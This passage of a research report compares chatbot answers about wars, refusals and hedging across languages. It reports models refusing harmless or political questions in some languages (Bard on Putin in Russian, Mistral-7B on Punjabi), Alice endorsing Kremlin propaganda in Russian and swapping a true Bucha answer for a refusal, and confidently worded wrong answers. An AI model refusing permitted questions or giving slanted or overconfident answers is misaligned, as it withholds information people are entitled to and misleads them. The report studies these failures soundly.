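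These comparisons measure the gap between estimates in two languages, not how close either estimate is to the true death toll. For the Israeli strikes, GPT-3.5's figures in both languages were well above those in Arabic news reports from the following days, which agreed with the Uppsala dataset. The lower Hebrew estimates were therefore probably closer to the recorded toll, though still too high. The dataset relies on international media, so it isn't an independent count.

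Steinert and Kazenwadel conclude that GPT-3.5 could not connect a particular strike with its own death toll. It seems to have used figures from better-known attacks, or running totals for a whole war. Well-known attacks tend to be deadlier, so this would inflate the estimates, especially in the victims' language, where such attacks receive more coverage. When there was little text about a strike, the model tended to deny that it had happened. A search of Turkish news fits this account, since it found a report with a death toll for only one of the 50 Turkish strikes. That report gave one death, while the Uppsala dataset gives five. The news archive had no Hebrew or Kurdish sources, so the researchers couldn't check the explanation in those languages.

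A repeat of the test on GPT-4 used ten strikes from each conflict. GPT-4 again gave higher estimates in Arabic and Kurdish and more denials in Hebrew and Turkish. It gave fewer denials overall and fewer exact figures. Twenty strikes are too few to show whether the gap had narrowed, and both models are now several generations old.

### Seven questions about Russia's war

For some chatbots, the prompt language matters more in questions about the war in Ukraine than in questions about a single strike on Nuseirat, even though the war is far better documented. In January 2026, the research project Policy Genome published an audit of six chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, the Chinese model DeepSeek, and Alice, the assistant of the Russian technology company Yandex. The project's founder describes the results in Samokhodskyi (2026), *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*. He asked each chatbot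 seven questions in English, Ukrainian and Russian. They covered well-known subjects of Russian disinformation, such as who provoked the war, whether Ukraine staged the massacre of civilians in Bucha, and whether the country had secret American bioweapons laboratories.

Alice endorsed Kremlin propaganda in six of its seven Russian answers (86%) and refused none of the Russian questions. In English, it refused six of the same seven questions. Samokhodskyi reports in *I tested Russia's AI* that the Russian answers blamed Ukraine and the West for starting the war and described the Bucha massacre as staged. In Ukrainian, Alice mostly either refused to answer or repeated pro-Kremlin narratives, according to Nilsson-Julien's (2026) Euronews article *Russia's war in Ukraine*.

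This gap differs in kind from the one in the election and health tests, where answers became less complete or less accurate in a second language. A Russian speaker who also knows English can't check Alice's Russian answers against its English ones, because the English ones contain almost nothing to compare.

When asked in English whether the Bucha massacre was staged, Alice first correctly answered that Russian forces were responsible, but within seconds a refusal replaced the answer. Samokhodskyi recorded the screen and calls the episode deliberate censorship. The model had produced the correct answer before some later step removed it, so missing information doesn't explain this refusal.

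The recording doesn't show who set the rule or exactly what triggered it. *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, Samokhodskyi's description of the method, states that the audit does not aim "to prove intent or infer causality". Censorship is still a plausible explanation, since Yandex operates under Russian state control of information. It is less clear that the same mechanism produced the false answers in Russian. The recording shows Alice replacing a true answer with a refusal in English, but not replacing a true answer with a false one in Russian, so the model may have generated the falsehoods directly.

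Samokhodskyi reports that DeepSeek was accurate in English and Ukrainian, while Nilsson-Julien says only that most of its answers in those languages were fully or partially accurate. In Russian, two of its seven answers (29%) used Kremlin terms. It called Ukraine's Maidan revolution of 2014 a "coup" and the invasion of 2022 a "special military operation" for "denazification". Nilsson-Julien adds that another 14% of its Russian answers, which would be one answer, contained misleading facts. Less digital text exists in Ukrainian than in Russian, so a shortage of text can't be why DeepSeek did worse in Russian.

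ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answered 86–95% of the questions correctly and never endorsed propaganda outright. ChatGPT was the most accurate. When asked about flight MH17, the Malaysian airliner shot down over eastern Ukraine in 2014, Grok gave Russia's denials but added that investigators had debunked them.

In 5–19% of cases, the Western chatbots presented what Samokhodskyi regards as an established fact as one view among several. When asked who had provoked the conflict, Grok said the matter was "highly contentious and depends on one's perspective". In another answer, a chatbot suggested that a full understanding required acknowledging concerns about NATO's expansion alongside Russia's actions.

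These figures can't be used to compare languages. A score of 95% is impossible with seven questions, so the percentages must combine answers in all three languages. The audit found a large gap between languages in Alice's answers and a smaller one in DeepSeek's, but its headline figures don't show whether the Western chatbots had one.

### Wrong facts, loaded terms and false balance

Audits of this sort tend to classify three different faults as propaganda. A wrong fact is a statement that conflicts with what is known. A loaded term carries one side's judgement, even if the rest of the sentence is accurate. False balance presents a well-established fact as a matter of opinion. The missile strike on the market in Qasr Halim, the invented town introduced earlier, illustrates the differences.

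| Fault | An answer about Qasr Halim | An answer about Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | No missile hit the market. | Ukraine staged the Bucha massacre. |
| Loaded term | The army cleansed the market, and 14 people died. | The "special military operation" began in February 2022. |
| False balance | Whether a missile hit the market depends on whom you ask. | Whether Russia invaded Ukraine is a matter of perspective. |

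An answer can have one fault without the others. The second answer about Qasr Halim gives the hospital's death toll correctly, so it would pass a test that checked only the number, but Salma would still notice which side the word "cleansed" came from. Euphemisms, such as the "long-standing tensions" that chatbots described in West Papua, can also slant an answer whose figures are correct.

False balance is the hardest of the three to judge, because giving both sides is often correct. In Qasr Halim the death toll is disputed, so an answer should give both the hospital's figure and the army's. But the army admits firing the missile that hit the market, so an answer should not present the strike itself as disputed. A grader therefore has to decide which facts are settled before judging whether an answer has treated them as open.

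Whether an answer about who provoked the war shows false balance depends partly on how the term is defined. International courts and UN investigations have documented Russia's aggression, as Samokhodskyi points out, so an answer that left open who invaded whom would be false balance. But the question can also be read as one about causes, and scholars disagree about how much weight to give NATO's expansion. An answer could describe that disagreement fairly and still state plainly that Russia invaded. Samokhodskyi's figures suggest that some answers were both factually correct and falsely balanced. Every Western chatbot scored at least 86% for accuracy, but at least one showed false balance in 19% of cases, and those shares add up to more than 100%.

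Some tests score false facts and slanted wording on a single scale. The Institute of the Estonian Language scored 60 models from 1 to 5 on their resistance to 14 Russian narratives, with 1 meaning that the model repeated Russian talking points, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*. The institute asked 75 questions in three languages, with neutral, biased and manipulative wordings. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest, but the grader was also a Claude model, which experts had validated. A low score on such a scale shows that an answer is flawed, but not whether it gave the reader a false fact or only slanted wording.

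In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) found a case in which two models gave much the same facts but reached opposite conclusions. They compared four publicly downloadable models: Google's Gemma 3, two adaptations of it for Ukrainian (Lapa and MamayLM), and one for Russian (Saiga). On each of ten subjects, the models had to split 100% between the documented position and the Kremlin's.

When asked in Russian whether Ukraine had a Nazi regime, Lapa gave the documented position 30% weight and Saiga gave it 95%. Both answers mentioned Ukraine's democratic institutions and the far right's poor election results, but Saiga called the Kremlin's claims propaganda, while Lapa treated them as arguments of equal standing. Lapa's fault was therefore false balance, which means a line-by-line fact-check might have found little to correct.

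Across the ten subjects in Russian, with a prompt that asked for careful analysis, Lapa gave the documented position 50.5% on average, compared with 70% for Gemma, 77.5% for MamayLM and 78% for Saiga. Lapa was 9.5 points below the four-model average in English and 18.5 points below it in Russian. Kamińska and Klynina stress the paradox that a Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian narratives least. But MamayLM also serves Ukrainian users and did almost as well as Saiga, so the result is better evidence about Lapa than about adapting models for Ukraine.

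The percentages are also unreliable. Asked whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation, Gemma wrote in Russian that the evidence in favour was "significantly stronger", but gave that position only 35%. It gave 75% when the same question was worded more casually.

### One war in 112 languages

The widest comparison so far measures agreement with each side's arguments rather than factual accuracy. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in September 2026. Each model rated how far it agreed with 20 statements about the war, ten times per statement in each of 112 languages, for a total of 67,200 ratings. The statements formed ten pairs, each with a pro-Russian and a pro-Ukrainian version, such as that Western sanctions were unjustified or that they were justified.

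Chupilkin subtracted the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from the average agreement with the pro-Russian ones. The result can range from −100 (complete agreement with Ukraine's side) to 100 (complete agreement with Russia's).

| Prompt language | Balance |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.5 |
| Swedish | −53.9 |
| Russian | −45.0 |
| Mandarin | −42.7 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.3 |

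The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but by very different amounts. Someone asking any of them in Russian would get a weaker form of the position the models express in Ukrainian, rather than Alice's version of the war.

Languages that drew relatively more pro-Russian ratings tended to belong to countries where the public views Russia more favourably (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries) and to countries that gave Ukraine less aid relative to their economies (−0.71 across 41 donors). Chupilkin suggests that the training text may include each side's wartime messages, but did not trace any of them there.

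Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation. A model that understands a language poorly may agree or disagree less firmly with every statement, which would push the balance towards zero and make its answers look more Russia-leaning than they are. This could affect Sango, which has very little digital text, but it is a much weaker explanation for Russian or Mandarin, which have plenty. Automatic translation may also have introduced errors, since nobody independently confirmed that the statements meant the same thing in all 112 languages.

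Several of the statements are also political judgements, such as whether a lasting peace requires limits on Ukraine's alliances, so a shift in agreement with them isn't an error rate. Still, a company that checked its model's answers on the war only in English would miss a 25-point difference between Ukrainian and Russian.

### How stable are the differences?

Earlier audits in the same three languages show how quickly such results can change. Kuznetsova, Makhortykh and colleagues had ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing Chat judge whether 25 statements were true, false or in between (*In Generative AI We Trust*, 2023). Five concerned the war in Ukraine, and the rest dealt with Covid-19, the Holocaust, climate change and LGBTQ+ debates. The researchers presented each statement without a source and also attributed it to four different sources, such as US or Russian officials.

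ChatGPT judged correctly 79% of the time in English, 70% in Russian and 68% in Ukrainian. Bing Chat did so 66% of the time in English, 70% in Russian and 66% in Ukrainian. In a statistical analysis of both chatbots, the prompt language had no significant effect on wrong judgements, but the chatbots were more likely to give no usable answer in Russian and Ukrainian than in English. They were also more likely to give no usable answer about the war and the Holocaust than about climate change.

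For *LLMs as information warriors?* (2024), Makhortykh, Baghumyan and colleagues put the same 28 questions about Russia's war to three chatbots in October 2023 and again in May 2024. Between the two rounds, Google replaced its chatbot Bard with Gemini.

| Accurate answers, October 2023 → May 2024 (%) | English | Ukrainian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Bard, then Gemini) | 64 → 75 | 96 → 61 | 56 → 25 |
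| Microsoft Copilot (formerly Bing Chat) | 46 → 64 | 64 → 54 | 46 → 57 |
| Perplexity | 61 → 96 | 64 → 89 | 4 → 82 |

All three chatbots improved in English, but Google's became much less accurate in Ukrainian and Russian, which a company tracking only its English scores would have missed. Bard had been more accurate in Ukrainian than in English, but its successor, Gemini, was more accurate in English. Part of the decline in Ukrainian came from questions that got no relevant answer, whose share rose from zero to 21%. In Russian, Gemini often replied that no definitive answer was possible, even to questions that Bard had answered correctly, such as whether the Azov regiment consists only of Nazis. Perplexity scored 4% in Russian in 2023 because it could hardly write the language.

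The audit also measured how often chatbots rebutted the Kremlin's view when they mentioned it, a rough measure of false balance. In May 2024, Gemini did so every time in Ukrainian, 75% of the time in English and 44% in Russian, the language in which the Kremlin's own media publish most. Perplexity's rates were much more even, at 100% in English, 92% in Russian and 89% in Ukrainian.

The accuracy scores depend on some strict definitions. The researchers counted "2022" as a false answer to the question of when the war began unless the answer also mentioned 2014, when Russia seized Crimea and fighting began in the Donbas region of eastern Ukraine. They also checked only the central claim of each answer. One answer wrongly said the full-scale invasion started in 2023, but this didn't affect its score because the question was about something else.

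Random variation between answers to the same question is a larger problem. For *Stochastic lies* (2024), Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues had four people enter the same 28 questions in English at about the same time in October 2023. Two of the four Bing Chat runs received different accuracy ratings on 53% of the answers, while the two most similar Perplexity runs differed on only 3%. When asked whether Ukraine had committed genocide in Donbas, Bard said no in one run and called it a realistic possibility in another. The chatbots' estimates of Russian soldiers killed by August 2023 ranged from 34,000 to 300,000, while the researchers accepted figures from 120,000 to 240,000.

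These repeated runs change how the table above should be read. Averaged over four runs, Bard's accuracy in English in October 2023 was 73%, not 64%, so Gemini's 75% seven months later was hardly an improvement. Copilot averaged 56%, which cuts its gain in English from 18 points to 8. Google's drops of 35 points in Ukrainian and 31 in Russian are harder to attribute to chance, but the researchers ran those questions only once per round.

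The same caution applies to the Policy Genome audit. If one of DeepSeek's two answers with Kremlin terms had come out differently, its rate would have fallen from 29% to 14%. Alice gave six endorsements in Russian and six refusals in English, a difference much too large to put down to one chance answer. Chupilkin repeated each statement ten times, so chance is also unlikely to explain the gap between Ukrainian and Russian.

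### Gaza, Sudan, Iran and Kashmir

There is very little research on other wars. Chupilkin's review of earlier research in September 2026 listed two studies that compared prompts in the languages of opposing sides. One was Steinert and Kazenwadel's, and the other used Russian and Ukrainian prompts about a disputed political document. No one appears to have published a test of how current chatbots answer the same factual questions about Gaza, Sudan, Iran or Kashmir in the languages of the people involved. The Israeli airstrikes in the GPT-3.5 study all took place before the Gaza war that began in October 2023.

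*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) is the nearest substitute. It includes prompts in local languages on several regional disputes, such as Turkish and Greek questions about the Aegean islands and Arabic questions about the blockade of Qatar. A language model then labels the stance of each translated answer. This method can show that a chatbot favours Greece when prompted in Greek, but not whether its account of the islands' history is accurate.

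*ConsistencyAI* (2025) varies the demographic group of the person asking, rather than the prompt language, and checks whether the facts in the answers stay the same. Of all its topics, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict had the widest spread of scores between models. One answer from the Chinese model Qwen-3 explained the conflict's origins by stressing that Arab leaders had rejected the UN's partition plan. That is true, but the emphasis puts the responsibility mainly on one side. An answer can thus be slanted by its choice of facts, even if it contains no wrong fact, loaded term or false balance.

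*Poli-Bias* (2026) compares how models treat the two countries in a conflict. In one invented scenario, Armenia's army recruits thousands of children from Azerbaijani communities, and the model has to classify the acts legally. In one pair of answers, a Mistral model began almost identically and treated the countries unequally only further down. *Propaganda Signals in LLMs* (Shabat, Guy and Radinsky) compares models' accounts of the war in Ukraine with Russian and Ukrainian news and Telegram posts, but it starts from event descriptions in English. Neither study measures whether a model's answers differ between languages.

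Steinert and Kazenwadel chose conflicts in which each side has its own language, so their method would be easier to extend to some wars than to others. Hindi and Urdu would allow a similar comparison for Kashmir, at least between Indian and Pakistani sources. In Sudan, the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces both address the public mainly in Arabic, so a chatbot could pick up either side's version of an attack from Arabic text. To study that war, researchers would have to compare answers in Arabic with answers in English or a local language such as Masalit or Fur, and check them against a record of what happened.

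## Do refusals and hedging also depend on the language?

Refusals and hedging both depend on the language, but the evidence on refusals comes mostly from older or smaller models. Google's former chatbot Bard refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English. One small model refused most harmless questions in Punjabi. Recent flagship models seem more consistent across languages in the few tests that include them, although those tests measure refusals by language only indirectly. Hedging varies between languages, and readers of different languages give the same hedge different weight.

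### Questions about Putin

In *The silence of the LLMs*, Urman and Makhortykh (2025) asked ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Bard political questions in English, Ukrainian and Russian to find out whether safeguards meant to prevent harmful output also hold back information that the Russian government would like to suppress. They compared answers about Putin's government with answers about the Russian opposition and about American and Ukrainian politicians, because safeguards that applied to politicians in general would affect all of these answers alike.

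Bard consistently refused to answer questions about Putin in Russian, even when Google Search could find the information. The figures of 90% and 19% come from a summary of the study in Barmettler (2026), *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*. Bard's behaviour also generally matched censorship guidelines that the Russian authorities had issued, according to leaked data related to Yandex. This doesn't show that Google followed the guidelines, since it could have arrived at much the same list by blocking sensitive subjects in Russian for its own reasons. Urman and Makhortykh later found that Gemini, Bard's successor, restricted more political information than Google had officially confirmed.

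When the chatbots did answer, they also gave false information more often in Russian and Ukrainian than in English. Bard made false claims about opponents of the Russian government, such as Alexei Navalny and Volodymyr Zelenskyy, more often than the other chatbots did. A Russian speaker could therefore be refused an answer about Putin but given false information about his critics. GPT-4 and GPT-4o made fewer factual errors, but still more in Russian and Ukrainian than in English.

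Samokhodskyi found that Alice, the Yandex assistant, refused most questions about the war in English but none in Russian, so Russian isn't always the language with more refusals.

Refusals can depend more on who built the model than on the prompt language. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* compares how Chinese and other models answer 145 political questions. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the gap between the two languages was smaller than the gap between Chinese models and the rest.

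Apart from language, the place a request is about also affects refusals. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models to write criticism of governments and leaders around the world, always from an internet address in Australia. The models were more than twice as likely to refuse when the target was a repressive government. The test concerned requests for critical writing, so it doesn't show whether the models would also withhold facts about those governments.

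### Harmless questions in Punjabi

Refusals of questions about Putin could reflect a policy on politics, but a refusal to name the capital of Kerala would be harder to explain by policy. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) tested ten models in 12 South Asian languages, including Hindi, Urdu, Punjabi and Odia. They wrote 500 prompts in English, and native speakers translated them. Most of the prompts were harmful or provocative, but 125 were harmless questions that any model should answer.

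Mistral-7B, a small model, refused 61.6% of the harmless questions in Punjabi (77 of 125), 30.4% in Bengali and 24% in Odia. Another small model, Qwen1.5-7B, refused 33.6% in Hindi and between 21% and 27% in five other languages. Llama 4, a larger and newer model from Meta, refused 23.2% in Telugu.

These are the highest rates among 120 combinations of model and language. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report overall refusal rates of 4–9% for harmless prompts, with Grok-3 and GPT-4o Mini among the lowest. They give no English rate, so the results show gaps among South Asian languages but not how each compares with English.

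A shortage of digital text doesn't fully explain the pattern either. Qwen refused most often in Hindi, which has more digital text than most of the other 11 languages.

Mistral refused more often than Claude Sonnet 4 but also gave far more unsafe answers. Over all 500 prompts in all 12 languages, Mistral refused 35% of the time and gave unsafe answers 46% of the time, compared with 27% and less than 3% for Claude Sonnet 4. Mistral refused harmless questions while complying with many harmful requests.

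GPT-4o sorted the answers into safe, unsafe, refused and ambiguous. On a sample of Punjabi answers, its agreement with human graders was 0.60, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is reliable enough to show that a rate of 61.6% is very high, but not to establish small differences between languages. If a model replied that it could not understand Punjabi, that would probably also count as a refusal, although it reflects poor language skills rather than caution.

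### Fewer refusals, more errors

When a model refuses less, some of the extra answers will be wrong, so it may not be more helpful. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, gave five models 61,514 professionally fact-checked claims in 30 languages. The models had to answer "true", "false" or, if they could not decide, "no verdict".

GPT-4o was the most accurate at 73%, but it gave no verdict on 43% of the claims. These figures add up to more than 100%, so the accuracy figure must cover only the claims on which the model reached a verdict. That means it judged about 42% of all claims correctly.

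| Share of all claims (%) | Correct | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 58 | 25 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 | 32 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 42 | 15 | 43 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41 | 34 | 26 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 34 | 30 | 37 |

The small Llama model gave more correct verdicts than GPT-4o, but also more than twice as many wrong ones. The better choice depends on how much damage a wrong verdict does. Mixtral had the disadvantages of both. It declined to judge more than a third of the claims and was right on only 53% of the rest, barely better than chance.

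Accuracy varied greatly by language. GPT-3.5 misjudged 50% of the Serbian claims and 46% of the Arabic ones, compared with 17% in German and 12.5% in Dutch. But the claims were locally sourced, so the Serbian set may have been harder than the Dutch one. The study also invited models to answer "no verdict", so it tested how they abstain when given permission, which most users never give. All five models are at least two years old.

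### The same ballot questions in four languages

Barmettler's study of Swiss referendums provides the best evidence that a model can behave almost identically across languages. He presented nine flagship models with 48 federal votes held between March 2021 and March 2026 and told them to answer only yes or no. The Swiss government publishes its voting booklets in German, French, Italian and Romansh, so the questions matched across languages without machine translation. Romansh has only about 60,000 regular speakers.

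GPT-5.4's votes were 98% consistent across the four languages, while Mistral Large's were 50% consistent. Someone who asked Mistral in French could easily get the opposite recommendation to the one a neighbour got in German.

GPT-5.4's consistency may come partly from having memorized the referendum results. In German, it voted the same way as the Swiss electorate in 47 of the 48 referendums. If it had learned the results in training, it could have repeated them in any language without weighing the proposals. That would still show that it can transfer facts between languages, but it would be weaker evidence of how it handles an open political question.

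The consistency score measures which way the models voted, not how often they refused. The clearest result on refusals is that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the votes in German when given the short version of the booklet. The other eight models refused at most two. Barmettler counted an answer of several paragraphs as a refusal, so some of Gemini's refusals may have been long explanations instead of a yes or no. Declining to vote is more defensible than declining to state a fact, because a company can reasonably decide that its chatbot should not take sides in a referendum.

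### How strong wording was measured

Chatbots can also mislead by sounding more certain than they should. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) measured this in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. The study tested GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1 on 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions, translated so that every language had the same set.

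Models' answers rarely indicate confidence unless prompted, so the researchers had to prompt for it. In each language, ten people wrote down phrases that express certainty or uncertainty. The researchers used the most common phrases in ten sample answers, half certain and half uncertain, and included these samples before each question. The models then answered in the same style, putting phrases such as "I think it's" or "It's definitely" before their choice.

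Three people per language graded how much certainty GPT-4o's wording expressed. "I think" counted as weak, "it is most likely" as moderate and "I am 100% sure" as strong. The graders agreed only moderately in English and less in Mandarin, mostly because they differed on what counted as moderate and what counted as strong. For the Llama models, the researchers trained classifiers to imitate the human graders.

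Rathi and colleagues define the overconfidence rate as the share of strongly worded answers that are wrong. For GPT-4o, it was 11% in English and 18% in Mandarin, the highest of the five languages. The average across all five was 15% for GPT-4o, 39% for the larger Llama model and 49% for the smaller one. For both Llama models, strong wording was almost useless for judging whether an answer was right.

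Part of the gap between English and Mandarin exists because GPT-4o was less accurate in Mandarin. Its baseline accuracy on these questions was 81% in English and 76% in Mandarin, so one would expect more Mandarin errors however it worded its answers. But it also used strong wording in 80% of its Mandarin answers, compared with 42% in English. Multiplying these shares by the overconfidence rates (18% in Mandarin and 11% in English) shows that about 14% of all Mandarin answers were both strongly worded and wrong, compared with 5% in English. A Mandarin reader would thus meet a confident error about three times as often, a much wider gap than the one between the overconfidence rates.

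### Why hedging did not protect Japanese readers

GPT-4o seemed more careful in Japanese, where it hedged in 59% of its answers, compared with about 4% in English. This matches ordinary usage, since Japanese speakers use expressions such as "I think" and "maybe" by default, while German and Mandarin speakers tend to use more emphatic ones.

To test how people respond to such wording, the researchers recruited bilingual speakers and showed them difficult geography questions, such as what the capital of Kiribati is. Below each question, participants saw only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...". They then chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up. The same people did this in both English and their other language, so differences between groups of people can't explain the result.

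The bilingual participants were significantly more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English translation. When most sentences are hedged out of habit, a reader learns little from any one hedge. A Japanese reader who sees "I think the school shelter is open" may take it to mean that the shelter is open, whereas an English reader may call first. The Japanese answers contained more hedges, but readers gave them less weight. These two effects roughly cancelled out, so the risk of relying on a wrong answer remained high.

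A developer could therefore make a model hedge equally often in every language and still mislead some readers more than others. Readers would probably be less likely to overlook a hedge that states what information is missing or out of date. For example, "The last report about the shelter is from six this morning" tells a reader what to check in any language, although Rathi and colleagues did not test sentences of this kind.

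The experiment used trivia, and someone deciding whether to leave home may read a hedge more carefully than the participants did. But the experiment may also understate the problem, because chatbots normally give plain answers with no expression of certainty. In earlier English-language research, people relied on such answers even more than on strongly worded ones.

### Hedging in newer models

Later work suggests that models newer than GPT-4o also hedge rarely, but it offers less evidence about differences between languages. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites 2025 research in which models prioritized helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty and so used few hedges.

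*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison of 11 models in 16 languages, and is mainly about political neutrality. For each of 14 topics, such as immigration and climate change, the models wrote texts for a position, against it and without taking sides. The prompt language had more effect than the choice of model on where the neutral texts fell between the two sides, and the exact wording of the request had more effect than either.

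Gemini 3 Flash then graded how much the one-sided texts hedged, from 1 for no hedging to 5 for hedging so heavy that it hides the position. Texts arguing against a position scored 0.43 points higher on average than texts arguing for it. They scored higher in all 16 languages, by between 0.18 and 0.71 points. The gap was large in English and German and small in Swahili and Japanese. Someone who asks for the case against an environmental policy therefore gets more caveats than someone who asks for the case in favour, particularly in English.

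The choice of model made an even larger difference than the language, with gaps from 0.11 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.88 for Aya Expanse. Gemini 3 Flash also did the grading, which is a reason for some caution about its score.

These numbers compare hedging between two sides of an argument, so a small gap in Japanese could mean that the models hedged both sides heavily or hardly at all. *Clash of Languages* also doesn't test whether hedged statements were more likely to be wrong, so it can't show whether the overconfidence that Rathi and colleagues measured in Mandarin has shrunk.

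Refusals were rare in the same experiment. Amayuelas and colleagues confirmed 790 refusals among almost 74,000 texts, or about 1%, and three models produced 84% of those refusals. GPT-5.4 mini refused 5.5% of requests, while Gemini 3 Flash and Mistral Large refused none. The models refused to argue against a position almost three times as often as for one.

Google's models appear at both extremes. Gemini 3.1 Pro would hardly ever vote in a Swiss referendum, while Gemini 3 Flash would write for or against anything on the list. These results come from different models doing different tasks, and a refusal rate for one kind of request is a poor guide to the rate for another.

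### When is a refusal the right answer?

Whether a chatbot should refuse depends on how likely its answer is to be right and on what happens if it is wrong. Suppose *p* is the chance that the answer is correct, *B* is how much better off the user is with a correct answer than with a refusal, and *H* is how much worse off the user is with a wrong one. Answering is better on average if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, or equivalently, if *p* is greater than *H* / (*B* + *H*).

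When Salma asks about the south road out of Qasr Halim, a wrong answer could send her towards an unexploded shell. If that would do nine times as much harm as a correct route would do good, the chatbot should call the road open only if it is more than 90% sure. A wrong death toll might do about as much harm as a right one does good, so the chatbot would need to be only more than 50% sure of the figure. A single threshold for all "questions about the conflict" would be too strict for the death toll or too lax for the road.

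Lower accuracy can justify refusing more often in one language than in another. If a model is right about roads 95% of the time in English but 80% in Arabic, it should answer in English and decline in Arabic. Forcing it to answer equally often would put Arabic speakers in more danger. Some small offline models gave harmful health advice in at least a quarter of their Hausa answers, and a refusal with a clinic's phone number would have been safer. The unfairness in such cases comes from the lower accuracy, and only better answers can remove it.

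Refusals may fall hardest on people who have nowhere else to ask. In Russia, for example, sanctions and regulation have greatly restricted access to Western AI models (Euronews, 2026), so someone whose chatbot refuses to answer may not have a good second one. Having no alternative raises *B*, the value of a correct answer, but it also raises *H*, because a person with no other source cannot discover that an answer was wrong. The lack of alternatives is therefore a strong argument against refusing when the chatbot is probably right, but a weak one when it is guessing.

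The case against refusing is strongest when the same system answers the question correctly in another language. If a chatbot tells an English speaker that the hospital in Qasr Halim has counted 14 dead, the figure is evidently neither unknown nor too dangerous to share. Refusing the same question in Arabic then withholds it from people whose relatives may be among the dead. The only remaining defence is that the system might garble the figure in Arabic, but that risk is small in a short sentence giving a number and its source. Bard's refusals to answer questions about Putin are hard to defend for the same reason, since it answered most such questions in English.

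Some information should stay private in every language, such as the address where a family is hiding from an armed group. A chatbot that refuses to reveal it in English but reveals it in Arabic is making the more dangerous kind of error.

Instead of refusing, a model can often give Salma a well-hedged answer that includes the useful information without guessing at the rest. Such an answer is possible for most questions about deaths, roads and shelters, and when it is, a blanket refusal is hard to defend.

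### What could cause the differences?

Four explanations are plausible, and more than one may apply to the same refusal. Developers may do most of their safety training in English, so models are worse at judging which requests to decline in other languages. A content filter, a separate program that checks questions or answers, may block certain words or subjects. The company may fear that answering would break a law. Or the model may be uncertain of the answer.

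Uneven safety training should cause errors in both directions, with harmless questions refused and harmful ones answered. Mistral-7B made both kinds of error in *IndicSafe*. But a model that understands Punjabi poorly would make the same errors even if its safety training had covered every language equally. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that standard tools for splitting text into units could process all 12 languages, but the tools came from two other language models, so this doesn't show how well Mistral reads Punjabi. Separating the two explanations would require asking Mistral to translate or summarise the harmless questions it refused.

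A filter is easier to detect because it blocks particular subjects, and may do so even when the model has an answer. Bard's refusals to answer questions about Putin in Russian fit this pattern, as does Alice's replacement of a true answer about Bucha with a refusal. However, Bard's refusals could also have come from training the model to avoid the subject in Russian.

A company might install a filter out of legal caution, but evidence of the filter doesn't establish that motive. The study of Chinese models comes closest to isolating the influence of government. The gap between Chinese and other models narrowed on less sensitive questions, which a general difference in technical quality wouldn't explain. The study's design still can't prove that censorship rules caused the refusals. Western companies' motives are harder to identify because fear of a lawsuit, fear of bad publicity and a principled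 decision to stay out of politics would all produce the same polite refusal.

Uncertainty can explain only part of why models abstain. If it were the full explanation, they would abstain mainly on questions that they would otherwise get wrong. The fact-checking study offers a partial test of this. All five models were less accurate on claims stated as facts than on claims worded as opinions (65% versus 79% for GPT-4o), yet the share of "no verdict" answers showed no consistent difference between the two kinds.

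To test whether a model's refusals in a particular language are justified, researchers could require it to answer the questions it had refused, then compare its accuracy on those with its accuracy on the questions it had answered without being forced. If most of the forced answers were wrong, the refusals had protected users from errors, but if most were right, the refusals had kept correct answers from them.

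## How does the training data produce these differences?

Both the quantity and the content of training data affect a model's answers. A model learns few facts from a language with little text, so it is more likely to answer wrongly or vaguely in that language. If a government controls much of what people publish in a language, answers in that language tend to favour the government, even when there is plenty of text.

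### How much text each language contributes

AI companies rarely publish the exact mix of languages in their training data. The nearest public figures come from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that many developers use as raw material. Common Crawl runs a language detector over each HTML page and counts the page under its main language. The figures are shares of pages, so a long report counts the same as a one-line notice.

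In the August 2026 crawl, 122 language categories each made up less than 0.1% of pages, according to Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated summary of the official statistics. Gujarati, with about 65.5 million native speakers, made up 0.0127%, and Amharic, with about 35 million, made up 0.0046%. A typical monthly crawl contains about two billion pages, according to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). At that size, these shares would be about 250,000 pages in Gujarati and 92,000 in Amharic, or one Amharic page for every 380 native speakers.

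W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* put English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%. German's share is hundreds of times larger than Gujarati's, although fewer than 100 million people speak German as their first language. The comparison is rough because the German figure is a share of websites and the Gujarati figure is a share of pages.

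Kashmiri's share rounds to 0.0000%, which would mean fewer than about 1,000 pages. This may be partly an undercount, because the detector recognises only 160 languages and can mislabel pages. Keenable estimates that the 122 categories have about 1.7 billion native speakers in total, but it could match speaker numbers to sources for only seven.

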